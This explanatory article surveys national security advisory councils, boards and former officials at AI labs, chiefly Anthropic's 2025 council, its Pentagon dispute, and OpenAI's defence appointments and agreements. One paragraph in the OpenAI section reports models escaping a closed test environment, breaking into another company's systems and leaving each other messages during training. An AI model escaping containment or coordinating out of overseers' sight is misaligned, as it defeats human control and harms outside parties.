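# National security advisory councils at AI labs since 2024

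## What a national security advisory council is

A national security advisory council is a group of outsiders, mostly former defence, intelligence or elected officials, whom a company names to advise it on its dealings with government. Companies that sell to governments have long had such panels, but they are newer among frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. The clearest example is the eleven-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council announced on 27 August 2025 by Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. Its stated purpose, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, is to help Anthropic support the US government and closely allied democracies in keeping a lasting technological advantage.

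Since 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs have also taken on former officials as directors, trustees and employees. The titles are easy to confuse, but the roles differ in who appoints the person, whether the person can vote on or veto a decision, what legal duties the role carries, and what the company has to disclose about it.

The company chooses an advisory council's members and can add more at will. Anthropic planned to enlarge its council as its public-sector partnerships grew, according to New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government*. Members give advice, which the company is free to ignore. Anthropic's council advises on uses of AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. An adviser owes the company whatever the two have agreed, usually confidentiality and some commitment about conflicts of interest.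 No general rule requires the company to publish the council's agenda, its advice or its members' pay.

### Five kinds of role

| Role | Who appoints | Vote or veto | Legal duties | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of an advisory council | The company | None | Those in the adviser's agreement | As a rule, nothing |
| Member of the board of directors | Stockholders; at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust for a majority of seats | A vote on the board's decisions | Fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders | At a listed company: name, pay and shareholding |
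| Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The serving trustees, after consulting Anthropic | A say in electing and removing four of seven directors | To use the Trust's powers for its stated purpose | Since October 2026, the Trust's governing agreement |
| Consultant to a board committee | The committee, or the company on its behalf | None | Those in the consultant's contract | As a rule, nothing |
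| Employee | Management | Whatever authority management delegates | Loyalty to the employer; senior officers also owe fiduciary duties | At a listed company: names and pay of the top executives |

The board of directors has legal authority over the company. It chooses and oversees the chief executive, and stockholders can ordinarily elect, remove and sue its members, according to Anthropic's 2023 explanation of its governance, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Stockholders can sue directors for breaching their fiduciary duties, the legal obligations to act with care and to put the company's interests before their own. Anthropic's directors have broader responsibilities than most because the company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, that it must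 balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

A former official on a board therefore has power that an adviser lacks. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Chris Liddell, a White House official in Donald Trump's first term, sits on Anthropic's. In October 2026, he and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis made up the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

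Board committees differ widely in their powers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI confirmed this power in a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) contrasted this committee with OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, whose staff assess risks and recommend safeguards but leave the decision to the chief executive or a delegate. He also described the role of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September 2026, as falling between director and adviser, because Christiano attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

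A consultant to a board committee has no more formal power than a member of an advisory council, and neither can compel the company to show them anything. But the consultant reports to directors, who can turn advice into a decision, and works on whatever the committee is considering. A council usually reports to executives, who may or may not pass its views upward.

Employees, by contrast, have daily access and often real operational authority, but management directs their work and can dismiss them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He now works for management, after helping to choose the people who oversee it. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a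 New American Security, a Washington think tank, has been a trustee and a member of the advisory council at the same time, but only his role as a trustee gives him influence over who sits on the board.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

The Trust has no close equivalent at other companies, and Anthropic has put national security specialists on it. It began as a clause in the company's 2021 investment documents and took its present form in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explained the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, having helped to draft it as Anthropic's outside counsel. Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, with almost no financial value, and gave them to the Trust. The shares carry the right to elect one of five directors at first, later two, and eventually a majority. By November 2026 the Trust could appoint and remove four of seven directors.

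Unlike most trusts, which benefit particular people, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware "purpose trust". Its trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances profit against its mission. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and serving trustees have since elected their successors to one-year terms after consulting the company. Anthropic said when the economist Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026 that trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time. Trustees can request any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, but the company may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. Advisers on an advisory council have no comparable right unless the company grants it by contract.

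Anthropic's trustees also have an advisory role. When Fontaine joined, the company described the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership on AI's benefits and risks. But the trustees do not run the company, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. A trustee could not, for example, vote down a defence contract. The trustees' main power is choosing directors, backed by a right to advance notice of certain major actions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, went further and credited the Trust with power to block important decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, found only the right to notice in the company's certificate of incorporation, and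 presumed that the Trust would have to stop an unwelcome action through the directors it had elected.

Others can also check the Trust. Under the 2023 terms, the company and groups of long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The 2026 share sale added further limits. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, so they can choose the three directors the Trust does not choose. The Trust also has less control over one of its own four seats, the "designated" seat. If the trustees name someone to it, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch.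 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the co-founders, sits on that committee. The commentator Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust.

It is harder to judge how independent the trustees are in practice. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which can be read as a safeguard for the mission or as a weakness. OpenAI's closest equivalent is its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. On paper, that power is stronger than the Trust's, but the Foundation owns 26% of the business, and many of its directors also sit on the commercial board.

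Outsiders could check little of this until Anthropic prepared to list its shares. In early October 2026 loops complained that the trust agreement was secret and that the Trust did not have to file anything publicly. Securities law led Anthropic to publish the agreement on 26 October, along with the terms of directors' pay, among the 33 exhibits to its registration statement catalogued in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has also begun reporting voluntarily. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trustees. Stock-market rules apply to an advisory council only in limited cases, such as when an adviser is also a director and the company pays that person separately for the advice.

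### The government's own advisory committees

The US government takes a lot of outside advice, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act has governed how it does so since 1972. Before a committee covered by the Act can meet, its agency must file a charter stating the committee's purpose, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet. The agency must balance the membership among points of view. A federal officer approves each agenda, attends the meetings and can adjourn them. The agency has to announce meetings in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, and open them to the public. It must also keep detailed minutes and let anyone inspect the committee's papers, except those exempt under freedom-of-information law. Most committees expire after two years unless the government renews them.

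These requirements don't apply to a company's council, because it advises a company. The Act would apply only if an agency had set up the council or used it as a source of advice, and the Supreme Court read that second condition narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). It held that the Act did not cover an American Bar Association committee, even though the Justice Department routinely sought the committee's opinion on candidates for judgeships. A lab's council could therefore discuss defence policy at every meeting, and its members could have many contacts at the Pentagon, without the Act requiring it to make its minutes public.

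The public learns only a limited amount from the official committees. Agencies may close meetings that deal with classified matters, and the Defense Policy Board, the Pentagon panel on which Fontaine served for four years, does much of its work in private. But the charter, the member list and advance notices of closed meetings are public, so an outsider can at least establish that a committee exists, what it is for and when it last met.

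In one prominent case, the labs advised the government. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which President Biden had ordered the previous autumn. The members included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, and civil-rights advocates, academics and elected officials. Their task was to advise the secretary, who appointed them, on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and transport. They had no vote on the department's decisions. Their most visible product was a framework that divided responsibilities among AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators, which the department published in November 2024. In January 2025 the new administration ended the memberships of all the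 department's advisory committees.

The board was also less open than public advisory bodies are usually assumed to be. Biden's order placed it under a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt a committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act if the department publishes a notice of the committee's purpose and membership. Even that notice is more than the law requires of a company.

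### Why labs want such advisers

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policies. It still prohibited using its services to develop weapons or harm people, but the change allowed it to take on defence customers whose work fell outside those limits. By July 2025 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) had agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Pentagon had signed OpenAI's in June, and in July it presented all four together as a way to develop advanced AI for national security work.

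The figure is a maximum. The deals were prototype agreements, made under a procedure that frees the Pentagon from many of its ordinary purchasing rules, and a successful prototype can lead to a larger production contract without a new competition. A lab that built its business on selling subscriptions and access to its models has little experience of this kind of contracting. It has to learn which offices control money for the next stage, how long budgets take and what terms an agency can accept, all of which people who have run defence programmes already know.

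Secrecy makes the market even harder to enter. Much of the work that intelligence and defence agencies want done is classified, so a company needs staff with security clearances and approved facilities, and its models have to run on government-accredited networks. An engineer without a clearance may be unable to learn what problem the customer wants solved. Former intelligence officials cannot pass on secrets, but they can explain how analysts work, what an agency will want to test before it trusts a system, and which safeguards will interfere with its work. Such safeguards are a current concern for Anthropic, which had already built Claude Gov, a version of its model for government users that "refuses less" when it handles classified material, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*.

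Congress sets the Pentagon's budget and uses the annual defence bill to put conditions on its purchases. Congressional intelligence and armed services committees also question agencies about their suppliers. A former senator can tell a lab which members care about an issue and how a provision is likely to fare, and may give the lab some credibility with both parties.

None of these needs requires a board seat with a vote. Someone who advises a few times a year can meet many of them, with less burden on both sides than a directorship and without a director's legal exposure. Tom's Hardware interpreted Anthropic's council commercially, as a way of "locking in its place" in the national security market. The timing is consistent with that interpretation, since the announcement came about six weeks after the Pentagon presented the July agreements, but it doesn't show how much of the council's work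 is salesmanship and how much is advice on where the technology should not be used.

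## Anthropic's council: members, purpose and record

Anthropic announced the council's eleven founding members on 27 August 2025. They came from most of the institutions that buy, fund or oversee US national security technology. Anthropic published short biographies with the announcement, including the other posts members held at the time, and Intelligence Community News reprinted them.

### The founding members

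| Former institution | Member | Earlier posts | Posts held in August 2025 | Political background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | Roy Blunt | Senator for Missouri; member of the intelligence committee | Chairman of Leadership Strategies at HB Strategies; boards of Nightwing and Tenet Healthcare | Republican |
| Senate | Jon Tester | Senator for Montana; chairman of the defence appropriations subcommittee | University of Chicago fellow; MSNBC analyst | Democrat |
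| Pentagon | Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defence | Chief executive of Spirit AeroSystems; boards of Leidos and CAE | First Trump administration |
| National Security Agency and Cyber Command | Dave Luber | The agency's director of cybersecurity; executive director of Cyber Command | None listed | Career civil servant |
| CIA | David Cohen | Deputy director; Treasury under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence | Lecturer at Yale Law School | Obama and Biden administrations |
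| Intelligence and Justice Department law | Christopher Fonzone | General counsel to the director of national intelligence; head of the Office of Legal Counsel | None listed | Obama and Biden administrations |
| Nuclear security | Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Chief executive of Wolverine Global | First Trump administration |
| Nuclear security | Jill Hruby | Head of the same agency; director of Sandia National Laboratories | None listed | Biden administration |
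| Congressional leaders' staff | Josh Hodges | National security adviser to Speaker Mike Johnson | VEON, a telecoms group; US-China commission | Republican staff |
| Congressional leaders' staff | Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer | Hoover Institution fellow; US-China commission | Democratic staff |
| Think tank | Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain | Head of the Center for a New American Security; trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Republican staff |

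Anthropic called the group bipartisan, which fits its membership. Five members had a Republican background, five had a Democratic one, and Luber had been a civil servant for 38 years. Some of the pairings look deliberate. Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby both ran the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, Gordon-Hagerty under Trump and Hruby under Biden. Hruby had also dealt with Anthropic before. In 2024, while she was in charge, the agency began testing whether Claude would reveal sensitive nuclear information.

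None of the council's eleven members had been a political appointee in Trump's second administration, which was buying from Anthropic. No member came from a civil-liberties group, although civil-rights advocates had sat on the Homeland Security board the year before.

Several members had other obligations that could affect their advice. Shanahan was a director of Leidos, one of the largest contractors to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Leidos could partner with Anthropic on one contract and compete with it on another, and Shanahan owed Leidos a director's duties in either case. Blunt was a director of Nightwing, which sells cyber and intelligence services to the government, and held a senior post at HB Strategies, a lobbying firm.

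Hodges and Kuiken still had public roles as commissioners on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security consequences of trade with China. The commission's leading recommendation in its 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. A commissioner who also advises a frontier lab helps write recommendations that could bring the lab money or change the rules it works under.

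Fontaine's position is the most unusual because his other post was in Anthropic's own governance. He had joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust less than three months before the company named him to the council. As a trustee, he helps choose directors who oversee the management he advises. Anthropic listed both posts in its announcement but did not explain how he would keep them separate.

He was still a trustee on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) noted that he was then one of only four trustees and treated his seat as a sign that Anthropic and the national security establishment were growing together. That criticism concerns his trusteeship, not the advisory council.

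### Three tasks and undisclosed terms

Anthropic asked the council to help identify and develop "high-impact applications" for the United States and its close allies, to deepen the company's partnerships with government, and to support industry standards that would promote a "race to the top". Anthropic uses "race to the top" to mean competition that pushes rival labs to behave more responsibly.

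Two of these tasks are commercial. Finding applications is product development, and deepening partnerships with agencies that buy software is close to sales. Anthropic was trying to build its government business quickly at the time. It had reached an agreement with the Pentagon in July and, about two weeks before announcing the council, had offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. The work on standards is harder to classify. Common standards could limit what every lab offers to the military, but standards modelled on Anthropic's existing safeguards would also help it against competitors.

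Some coverage described the council's role as more supervisory than Anthropic did. Werner (2025), in *Anthropic Launches National Security Advisory Council to Guide AI Use*, wrote that the council would help shape the responsible use of AI in government, and the radio station 97.9 WEVE carried a report that it would shape standards for "security, ethics and compliance". Anthropic's announcement (2025) mentions responsible use only in the task about standards. None of the three tasks involves reviewing contracts, approving particular uses or deciding what Claude should refuse to do.

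Anthropic disclosed very little about how the council would work. It did not name a chair, terms of office or a meeting schedule. It did not say whether members would receive pay or shares, or whether someone like Shanahan would have to step out of a discussion that affected another of his companies. It does not appear to have published any of this since. Members may well have signed conflict-of-interest agreements, as advisers to large companies often do, but outsiders cannot check.

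Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company, so Fontaine, who is a trustee, presumably receives no shares for his council work. That restriction doesn't apply to the other ten members. This has mattered more since the share sale, because an adviser with stock in Anthropic would gain directly from a large government contract.

Anthropic does not seem to have added the additional members it promised "in the coming months". Its page still listed eleven members in September 2026, and no additions or departures are publicly known. The page is a dated news item, though, so the company might not have updated it if someone had quietly left.

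On the cover of its October 2026 registration statement, Anthropic described its governance at some length, including the Trust and the special shares for founders and employees, but did not mention the council. Securities law seldom requires a company to describe such a group.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Six months after the announcement, Anthropic came into dispute with the defence department, the customer that several council members knew best. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to a later court opinion, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026),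 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new language.

Amodei refused on 26 February, but he did not rule out working with the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the work Claude was already doing for national security agencies, and accepted that the government makes military decisions.

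He gave different reasons for the two exceptions. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records, at scale, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not rule this out. On weapons, his main argument was that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but it had not accepted.

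According to Amodei, the Pentagon had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to designate the company a supply chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory because they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

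The next day, Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, and the Pentagon and OpenAI announced a deal. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Semafor noted that the government usually reserves the designation for companies, such as China's Huawei, that come from unfriendly countries, and that the military had recently used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

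Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how far the ban reached. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) maintained that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, so a defence contractor could keep using Claude for other work. In its filing for investors, Anthropic warned that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). By its own count, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models by June (Fortune, 2026).

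Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The notice that Amodei described on 5 March cited a Defense Department procurement statute. The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic sued in a federal district court in California on 9 March, alleging violations of administrative law and its First Amendment right to free speech, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). It also petitioned the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

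In August the California judge largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company. But on 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Because the cases concerned separate designations, Anthropic could win one and remain excluded under the other. The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. The California judge thought the Pentagon was punishing the company for its speech. The D.C. Circuit majority attributed the action to the Pentagon's failure to get a contract term it considered essential, not to Anthropic's support for AI regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority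 also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

The majority described the working relationship less favorably to Anthropic than Amodei had. He had written that the company had never objected to a particular military operation and that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the adoption of Claude. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and that the two sides had argued over whether the contract barred its use in an ongoing overseas operation. Both accounts could be accurate if the blocked tasks fell outside the two exceptions, but the Pentagon still had a practical complaint as well as a disagreement of principle.

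On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in early December 2026, with the exclusion in force.

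The administration was divided. In early September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government trusted Anthropic and that the company was "back on the right side". The next day Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

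### The members' part in the dispute

The council was meant to deepen partnerships with government, but within six months the most important partnership had collapsed. That doesn't necessarily reflect badly on its members, because Hegseth's order applied to the department's AI contracts generally, and an advisory council with no authority in government had little means of changing it.

Several members nevertheless had experience directly relevant to the dispute. Shanahan had run the Pentagon, Tester had overseen its budget in the Senate, and Fonzone had been the intelligence agencies' senior lawyer. Amodei did not mention the council or any of these members in his statements of 26 February and 5 March. When Anthropic tried to repair relations with the administration, its employees did the visible work. It sent senior technical staff to Washington in June to argue against an export control,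 and according to Curi, Tom Brown, a co-founder, had a growing role in its dealings with the White House.

Other former officials defended Anthropic in public. On 5 March, 35 people wrote to the leaders of the Senate and House armed services committees to object to the designation. The signatories included Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, three former secretaries of the Navy or Air Force, and several retired admirals and generals, alongside business leaders and civil-liberties advocates. They argued that Congress had meant the power to be used against companies beholden to foreign adversaries, and that using it against a US firm over its safeguards was "a category error". They also wanted Congress to set the rules for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, rather than have them settled in a contract negotiation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI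 Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026) lists all the signatories, and none of the council's eleven members is among them.

Another group of former officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing in October. The summary in Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* named only Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and referred to the others as former national security officials, so it doesn't show whether a council member was among them.

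The members' absence from the March letter is weak evidence of what they thought. Such letters are persuasive partly because their signatories seem to have nothing to gain, so the organisers may have preferred people with no ties to Anthropic. Confidentiality terms or other posts could also have kept members quiet. Shanahan was a director of a company that depends on Pentagon contracts, and Hodges and Kuiken sat on a commission that answers to both parties in Congress. Some members may also have agreed with Hegseth that a supplier should not restrict the military's lawful uses of its product.

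No one can infer the council's advice from Anthropic's actions. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, but he may have done so with the members' support, against their advice or without asking them.

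## Former officials at OpenAI and other labs

When Anthropic launched its council, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced one, according to a Reuters report that 97.9 WEVE carried. No other frontier lab appears to have announced one between then and early December 2026. This is more certain for OpenAI, which publicises its senior recruits, than for Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI or the French company Mistral, any of which could have a little-noticed advisory panel.

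The publicly known appointments are of individuals. Meta, for example, appointed Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, to its board in 2025 and made her its president in January 2026. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, has advised Mistral since its early days. OpenAI's appointments are the best documented and include consultants, a director and employees.

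### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, during a dispute about safety rather than defence. The committee replaced a safety team that had broken up after several of its leaders quit, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024). It had little independence at first because Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors leading it, five senior employees also sat on it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to review the company's safeguards over 90 days.

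In the same announcement, OpenAI (2024) said it would consult two former officials to support the committee. Rob Joyce had been the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity until that spring and was already advising OpenAI on security. John Carlin had run the Justice Department's national security division. As consultants, they had no vote. Anthropic later recruited Dave Luber, Joyce's successor at the agency, for its council.

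Paul Nakasone joined the committee about two weeks after it began, and OpenAI also gave him a seat on its board. He had led both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command from 2018, under Trump and then Biden, until he retired in February 2024.

OpenAI (2024) gave cybersecurity as its reason. It wanted help protecting its training supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. It also expected him to help it understand how AI could detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. The announcement did not mention defence customers, although OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses five months earlier.

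The committee has since become more independent and more powerful. Altman left it in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation but remained responsible for safety and security across the whole company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Kolter has no vote on the commercial company's board, whereas Nakasone became a full director of both the company and the foundation. Nakasone was still on the committee in 2026, and according to Inside Philanthropy, it can require fixes or delays before a model's release. He therefore has a say in whether OpenAI releases a model, while members of Anthropic's council have no such say at Anthropic.

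In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the committee while still working for the government. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the centre loses one of its best-qualified people for its main technical work.

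The committee's hardest test so far was an accident during training. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least one other company's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, traced the problem back two months, to models that had learned to get onto the internet while OpenAI was still training them. In May a team had noticed agents on unrelated tasks leaving each other messages, but did not understand what this meant. Nakasone's background in cyber operations is relevant to such an incident, but the committee's power to stop a release is of limited use when a model causes harm before anyone has proposed releasing it.

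### Former officials on OpenAI's staff

Katrina Mulligan has the most hands-on role of OpenAI's recruits. She spent more than 15 years in defence, justice and intelligence posts, most recently as chief of staff to Christine Wormuth, Biden's secretary of the Army, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*. She now leads national security work at OpenAI for Government, the unit that combined OpenAI's existing government business. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in June 2025 she was working on four projects, involving the national laboratories, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the defence industry.

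In the UCLA School of Law interview *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), Mulligan described spending her days designing safeguards, structuring agreements with the Pentagon and negotiating their terms. Her superiors can overrule her, but she helps write terms that an outside adviser might at most comment on. She said she moved to the industry because she had become convinced that AI companies would make the decade's most important national security decisions. She also thinks the US government is adopting AI too slowly, and faster adoption would benefit her employer, which sells to the government.

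Dan Driscoll's position is harder to classify because his duties are mostly an adviser's, but OpenAI hired him into a job inside the company. It named him senior counselor for national security modernization, a new role, on 2 November 2026, two months after he left office as secretary of the Army. OpenAI described his work as advising its senior leaders and outside partners, particularly on working with US allies, and helping its own teams understand what security institutions need. These duties don't include authority over contracts or model releases.

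Driscoll had been responsible for nearly a million soldiers. In office he promoted cheap battlefield drones and wanted the military to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, a change that helps companies like OpenAI. He had also travelled around Europe to broker talks on ending the war in Ukraine. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his new job builds on Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for strengthening allies' cyber defences, which OpenAI has opened to Ukraine among other countries.

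He may have little influence with the Pentagon's current leadership, because he resigned after months of tension with Pete Hegseth over promotions and the scale of modernisation, but he was a law-school classmate of Vice President JD Vance. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, saw the appointment as part of a trend of hiring significant officials to strengthen OpenAI's business with government (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). The short gap between the two jobs raised questions about conflicts of interest.

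OpenAI has also recruited from the civilian side of government. Dean Ball, who primarily wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, joined its staff in June 2026 to help its leaders shape policy on frontier AI, according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*.

### The classified-network agreement

OpenAI's defence business grew alongside these appointments. Later in 2024, after Nakasone joined, the company partnered with the weapons maker Anduril to combine its models with Anduril's data on drone threats. On 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Altman announced the deal that night, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Gives Pentagon AI Model Access After Anthropic Dustup* (2026) reported.

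OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses OpenAI will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two closely resemble the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. But OpenAI accepted wording that lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", which is very close to what Hegseth had demanded of Anthropic.

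OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as its Pentagon contract to enforce its limits. The Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, so it can't install them on a drone or missile. OpenAI runs its own safety filters and can update them. Its engineers with security clearances work with the government, and its safety researchers stay involved. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

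The contract is weaker on weapons than OpenAI's summary of it. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban depends partly on rules the Pentagon writes for itself. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, and that later changes would not loosen it. The published wording supports that reading because it cites the Pentagon's weapons directive by its January 2023 date, but it doesn't explicitly state that a later version would have no effect.

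On 2 March the two sides added language on surveillance. It bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources, the gap in the law that Dario Amodei had criticised. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. These agencies include the National Security Agency, which Nakasone used to run. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation.

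The Pentagon planned to set up a working group of frontier labs, cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff to discuss new capabilities, privacy and security. OpenAI said it would take part. The government sets the agenda in such a group and the companies advise it, the reverse of how a lab's council works.

### Principles and a programme for oversight

OpenAI took outside advice from only one person, David Kris, when it wrote its general rules for this work. Kris, who had run the same Justice Department division as Carlin, was engaged to help facilitate the process and give his independent judgment, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI also held listening sessions with employees. Kris's task was narrower than that of Anthropic's council, but it resulted in a set of principles that OpenAI published on 8 July.

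The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or official oversight. They don't rule out offensive operations or help with choosing targets. A person doesn't have to approve each action a weapon takes, as long as people have made informed decisions about matters such as the type of target, the area and the duration. OpenAI considers this consistent with its February limits, but the phrase "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" sounded much stricter.

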